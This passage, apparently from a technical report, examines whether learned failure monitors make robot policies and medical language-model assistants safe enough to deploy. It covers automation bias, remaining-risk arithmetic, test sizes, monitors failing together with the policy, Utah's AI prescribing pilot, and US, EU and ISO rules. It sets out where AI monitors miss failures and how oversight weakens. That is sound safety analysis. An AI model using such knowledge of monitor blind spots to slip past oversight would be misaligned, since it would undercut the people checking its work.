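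Language-model advice seems to have a similar effect. The psychology review cites a randomised trial in which physicians who used a language model showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses. In a simulation with about 20 residents and language-model risk estimates for breast imaging, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found that the odds of automation bias were about a tenth as high at the more advanced of two training levels. The size of that difference is very uncertain because the sample was so small.

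*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics that compared notes by physicians who had received a chatbot's report on the patient with notes by physicians who had not. A classifier could hardly distinguish the two sets of notes, so the physicians were probably not copying the chatbot's assessments. The comparison doesn't show whether they would have noticed a wrong assessment.

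A monitor can reduce the number of errors caught if clinicians check unflagged answers less carefully. Suppose clinicians who check every answer without a monitor find 60 of 100 errors. A monitor then flags 52 of the 100, and the clinicians act on 90% of those alarms, which catches 47. If they check the unflagged answers as carefully as before, they find 60% of the remaining 48 errors, for a total of about 76. If they become less careful and find only 20%, the total is about 56, fewer than without the monitor. To match the original 60, they must find about 27% of the unflagged errors. The monitor's sensitivity in this example is SingProbe-Med's at its loosest setting, and the other numbers are invented. A hospital could measure the real ones by planting known errors that the monitor doesn't flag and counting how many the clinicians find before and after it installs the monitor.

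## Deciding whether the evidence allows deployment

The decision to deploy depends on how often the whole system still fails with the predictor running and someone or something responding to its alarms. A team can estimate this from rates it has already measured:

remaining failure rate = π(1 − s) + π·s·(1 − r) + (1 − π)·f·q

π is the failure rate without a monitor, and s is the share of failures with an alarm in time, so π(1 − s) covers failures with a late alarm or none. r is the share of timely alarms that lead to a rescue, so π·s·(1 − r) covers failures that the system predicted but nobody prevented. f is the false-alarm rate, and q is the share of false alarms that ruin an attempt that would have succeeded.

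### The risk that remains in two examples

The robot case uses the earlier example of 1,000 attempts, 10% of which fail. At its middle threshold, the probe from Rogers and colleagues raises timely alarms for 55% of failures and false alarms in 25% of successes. The response to an alarm rescues 60% of the failing attempts it reaches in time, but 5% of false alarms make the robot drop something it would have placed safely.

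The clinical case continues the example of 10,000 answers, 5% of them harmful, with SingProbe-Med at its loosest setting. It assumes that clinicians correct 90% of the harmful answers it flags, and that 1% of false alarms harm a patient by delaying good advice. The rates of rescue and of harm from false alarms are invented in both cases. The "shift" columns double the failure rate and halve the share of failures caught.

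| | Robot | Robot, shift | Clinic | Clinic, shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts or answers | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Failures without a monitor | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
| No alarm in time | 45 | 145 | 241 | 741 |
| Alarm in time, no rescue | 22 | 22 | 26 | 26 |
| Harm from false alarms | 11 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| **Remaining failures** | **78** | **177** | **277** | **776** |

The robot's monitor prevents only about a fifth of the failures. If 15% of false alarms ruined an attempt instead of 5%, it would prevent none on balance.

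A better policy would help more than a better monitor here. Halving the policy's failure rate would cut the remaining failures from 78 to about 45, while halving the monitor's misses would cut them only to about 65. If the owner accepts one dropped pot in 100 attempts, the alarm and the response together would have to prevent at least 90% of failures, and no robot study so far has come close to that.

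After the shift, the number of failures doubles and the monitor catches half as large a share of them as before, so the number of timely alarms stays at 55 for the robot and 259 for the clinic. A team that looks only at its alarms would notice almost no change, even though the number of failures without an alarm roughly triples.

The clinical totals assume that nobody checks answers that raise no alarm. They also count all harm equally, so severe failures need a separate calculation.

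### How much testing a claim needs

Every rate in the table comes from a limited test. In the robot test, 23 of 51 failures (45%) had no timely alarm, which is compatible with a true rate of about 31% to 59%. From that uncertainty alone, the robot's remaining failures could range from about 70 to 87.

A developer who wants to claim a very low miss rate will usually present a test with no misses at all. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent failures is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for m gives, to a close approximation when n is large,

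m ≈ 3/n

If a predictor misses none of the n failures in a test, its true miss rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence. No misses in 30 failures therefore supports a claim of "below 10%", and no misses in 300 supports "below 1%". The 3 rises to about 4.7 with one miss and about 6.3 with two, so a developer with one miss needs about 470 failures to claim a miss rate below 1%.

Here n is the number of failures, not attempts. The robot in the example needs about 3,000 attempts to produce 300 failures, and the medical assistant needs about 6,000 answers. Clinicians have to judge every answer, flagged or not, which takes 500 hours at five minutes each.

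Failures from the same task, scene or patient tend to resemble one another, so they provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated failures. Survey statisticians use a standard correction:

effective n = n / (1 + (k − 1)·ρ)

where k is the number of failures in each group and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Suppose the 300 failures come from ten tasks, with 30 each, and ρ is 0.2. The effective number is 300/6.8, or about 44, and the claim weakens from "below 1%" to "below 7%". If all failures within a task were identical, the test would contain only ten independent cases, and the miss rate could be as high as 26%.

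If a test has no misses, the team can't estimate ρ directly, because every failure had the same result. The team can instead look at how much the failure scores vary within and between tasks. It can also spread the testing over more tasks, wards and weeks, which is usually better than repeating the same ones.

### When the monitor fails together with the policy

If a probe shares the policy's hidden states, multiplying their failure rates doesn't reliably show how often both will miss a danger, because their misses may not be independent. Safety calculations often multiply the failure rates of two safeguards, but this works only when the misses are independent. In that case, two safeguards that each miss 10% of dangers would both miss the same danger only 1% of the time.

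In an invented example, sunlight glares on a robot's camera in 5% of attempts. With glare, the policy fails 80% of the time and the probe misses 90% of those failures. Without glare, the policy fails 6% of the time and the probe misses 20% of those failures. In 1,000 attempts there are 97 failures, and the probe misses about 47 of them. Multiplying the 97 failures by the probe's miss rate averaged over all attempts (23.5%) would give an estimate of only 23.

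If the gripper also had a force sensor that missed 20% of failures, with or without glare, the probe and the sensor together would miss about 9 failures. A second probe on another layer of the same network would probably help much less, since the glare affects that layer too.

A separate model is a partial solution. Sentinel, the monitor in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, combines a plan check with a vision-language model that assesses whether the task is progressing. But if that model uses the same camera as the policy, glare can still cause both to fail.

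Hard limits don't depend on predicting failures. A controller can cap the gripper's force or the arm's speed whatever the policy outputs. Impact energy grows with the square of speed, so halving the maximum speed cuts the maximum impact energy to a quarter, including in failures that nobody predicted. In a hospital, the ordering system can block any dose above a fixed maximum, regardless of the language model's confidence.

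These limits don't prevent every kind of harm. A speed limit won't stop a robot from dropping a pot, and a dose limit won't help an asthma patient whom the assistant tells to wait. A dose limit based on body weight also fails if it uses the same wrong weight from the patient's record as the model did. Limits are most useful where the worst harm comes from too much of something, because the team can then state the worst case without knowing how often the model is wrong.

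### From silent running to routine use

A sensible first stage is silent running, where the predictor scores every case but nobody sees the alarms. This measures the failure rate, the misses and the false alarms under real conditions, before responses to the alarms can change the outcomes. Silent running doesn't make the underlying system safer, so during this stage a robot should handle objects that won't break, such as plastic pots, and a clinician should approve every medical answer.

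The next stage is supervised use, in which the alarms now trigger a response while a person still watches each attempt or approves each answer. The team can measure r and q, the effects of the response, only at this stage. But if a robot stops at every alarm, nobody can tell which of those attempts would have succeeded. Where it is safe, the system should therefore ignore a random share of its alarms so that the team can compare the results.

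With enough evidence, the team can move to sampled review, in which staff check every flagged case and a random sample of the others. In the clinical example, 2.7% of the answers without an alarm are harmful, so a sample of 300 should contain about 8 harmful ones. After the shift, 8.4% are harmful, so a sample of the same size should contain about 25. Staff can detect this increase from the sample, though it does not show up at all in the count of correct alarms.

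The predictor goes back to silent running whenever the model, camera, gripper, system prompt or sampling temperature changes. If a team rents its model, the contract should specify the model version, because otherwise the vendor may change it without anyone at the hospital knowing.

The team should also write a withdrawal rule before it starts, while nobody has a reason to defend the system. The rule should name the trigger, the person who can act on it and what replaces the system. In the clinical example, the hospital could return to full review whenever a monthly sample of 300 answers contains 15 or more harmful ones. This would happen by chance in about 2% of months if conditions stayed the same, and in about 99% of months after the shift. A single severe injury should trigger the rule regardless of the sample.

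### What Utah's prescribing pilot can show

A pilot in Utah has a similar structure. On October 5, 2026, Nolla Health began offering an AI system that prescribes acne creams and gels to adults without a doctor's visit. The published safeguards are physicians' reviews and fixed rules, and do not include a hidden-state predictor.

Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported that the pilot has three stages of physician review. The company describes them in ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026). In the first stage, two physicians independently approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it reaches the patient. In the second, which covers up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards. In the third, a physician reviews a 10% sample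 each month, along with every case involving an escalation or a side effect.

Accounts of the later stages differ. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes daily reviews in the second stage and weekly samples in the third. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes weekly reviews in the second stage and monthly samples of at least 10% in the third, which matches the company's account.

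To advance, the system needs at least 95% agreement with physicians and no missed "hard stops", the rules that exclude patients such as minors, pregnant women and people with severe acne. The company says there must also be no serious adverse events, and the state must approve each step in writing.

These numbers support modest claims. If 500 patients have no serious adverse event, the true rate is probably below 0.6%. If physicians disagree with 5 of the first 100 prescriptions, which still meets the 95% target, the true rate of disagreement could be about 10%. Physicians can also agree with a prescription that is wrong, and the target gives the same weight to a disagreement about the strength of a cream as to one about a missed infection.

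The strength of "no missed hard stops" as evidence depends on how many patients should have triggered one. If only 20 of the 500 should have, catching all 20 is still consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 14%.

A 10% sample catches common errors much better than rare ones. If a wrong prescription causes no complaint or side effect, it has one chance in ten of reaching a reviewer. The sample would have a 95% chance of including at least one such prescription only if there were 29 or more of them.

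KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* quotes the company's chief medical adviser as saying the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. ASCO AI in Oncology reports the company's statement that clinicians agreed with over 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. This evidence is useful, but its weight depends on how serious the disagreements were.

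Evidence on this scale seems reasonable for acne creams, because most mistakes are mild and a patient can stop using the cream. It would be far too little for triage. If one message in 100 described an emergency, 500 patients would include about five emergencies, and a system that caught all five could still have a true miss rate as high as 45%. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy is likewise less willing to test uses where a wrong answer does more harm or is harder to undo.

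The fixed rules probably protect patients more than the early statistics do. The AI can't order oral medication, whatever it concludes about a patient. The rule excluding severe acne is weaker if the AI itself judges severity from the photographs, because a single misreading could then cause it both to prescribe the wrong treatment and to fail to exclude the patient.

If a severe adverse event, a data breach or a critical system failure occurs during the pilot, the company must report it within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to reviewing every prescription. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also bars the company from using its terms of service to escape liability for physical harm. The agreement lasts twelve months and is explicitly not a state endorsement.

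Two other Utah pilots, both limited to refills of existing prescriptions, have stricter counts. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion Health needs over 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and over 99% on the next 1,000. In the other pilot, Doctronic's AI originally became eligible for less supervision after 250 prescriptions in total. The state changed this to 250 in each group of medications, so that easy refills in one group no longer count toward reduced supervision in another. For the same reason, a team testing a predictor should count failures separately for each task or type of patient.

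### What the law and safety standards accept

The Utah agreement changes only state rules. The federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) still regulates medical devices, including software. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether Nolla's system is a device that needed FDA review before the pilot began.

Since 2016, US law has excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. To qualify, the software must be for health professionals, must not analyse medical images or signals, and must let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation. Nolla's app serves patients directly and analyses photographs, so it seems to fail the first two conditions. A consumer triage assistant isn't for professionals either. A probe that shows a doctor only a score probably wouldn't meet the last condition.

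If a product is a medical device, the manufacturer can present a learned monitor as one of its risk controls, but must still show that the product is safe and effective for its intended use. US law also lets the FDA approve a plan for future changes, including how the manufacturer will test them. This suits a probe that needs retraining after each model update, as long as the plan also covers the update to the language model.

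In the European Union, the main duties for high-risk AI are not yet in force. They include risk management, automatic logs, human oversight, and suitable levels of accuracy and robustness. They were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but according to Cooley, an amending regulation that took effect on July 27 postponed them. The Council announcement published as EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The AI Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk stand-alone use. Medical software that already needs outside assessment as a device falls under the 2028 date, while the existing device rules continue to apply.

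The AI Act sets no maximum miss rate. It requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system can understand its limits, override it and stop it, and it mentions automation bias. An alarm could help them, but a hospital couldn't meet the requirement by installing a probe and leaving unflagged answers unsupervised. A predictor that serves as a safety component of a regulated product can also count as a high-risk system itself and need its own documentation and testing.

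The EU's machinery regulation comes closest to accepting a learned safeguard for robots. Its 2023 text, due to apply from January 2027, requires an outside body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "self-evolving behaviour", which implies that such components can be acceptable in principle. It is less clear whether the phrase covers a probe that stays fixed after training. The July 2026 regulation also amended the machinery rules (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026), so a manufacturer should check the current wording.

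Robot safety standards require much higher reliability than robot probes have shown so far. ISO 13849-1, which is widely used for the safety-related parts of machine controls, grades protective functions by how often they may fail dangerously. Performance level d, a common requirement for a robot's protective stop, means fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. If a robot needs the stop once an hour, that is roughly one missed stop in a million. The robot probes tested so far miss tens of failures in every hundred.

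No realistic test could close that gap. By the 3/n rule, a developer would need about three million hours without a miss, or more than 340 years on one robot. For conventional stops, engineers achieve this reliability by duplicating critical parts, and they calculate it from the known failure rates of switches and relays. These methods don't work for a neural network, which can give a wrong score even when every component is working.

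None of these rules appears to assign a learned predictor a fixed amount of credit. For now, a team should treat the predictor as an extra layer and repeat the remaining-risk calculation with s set to zero for any failure that could injure someone. If force limits, certified stops and human review don't keep that risk acceptable without the predictor, the team shouldn't deploy the system.
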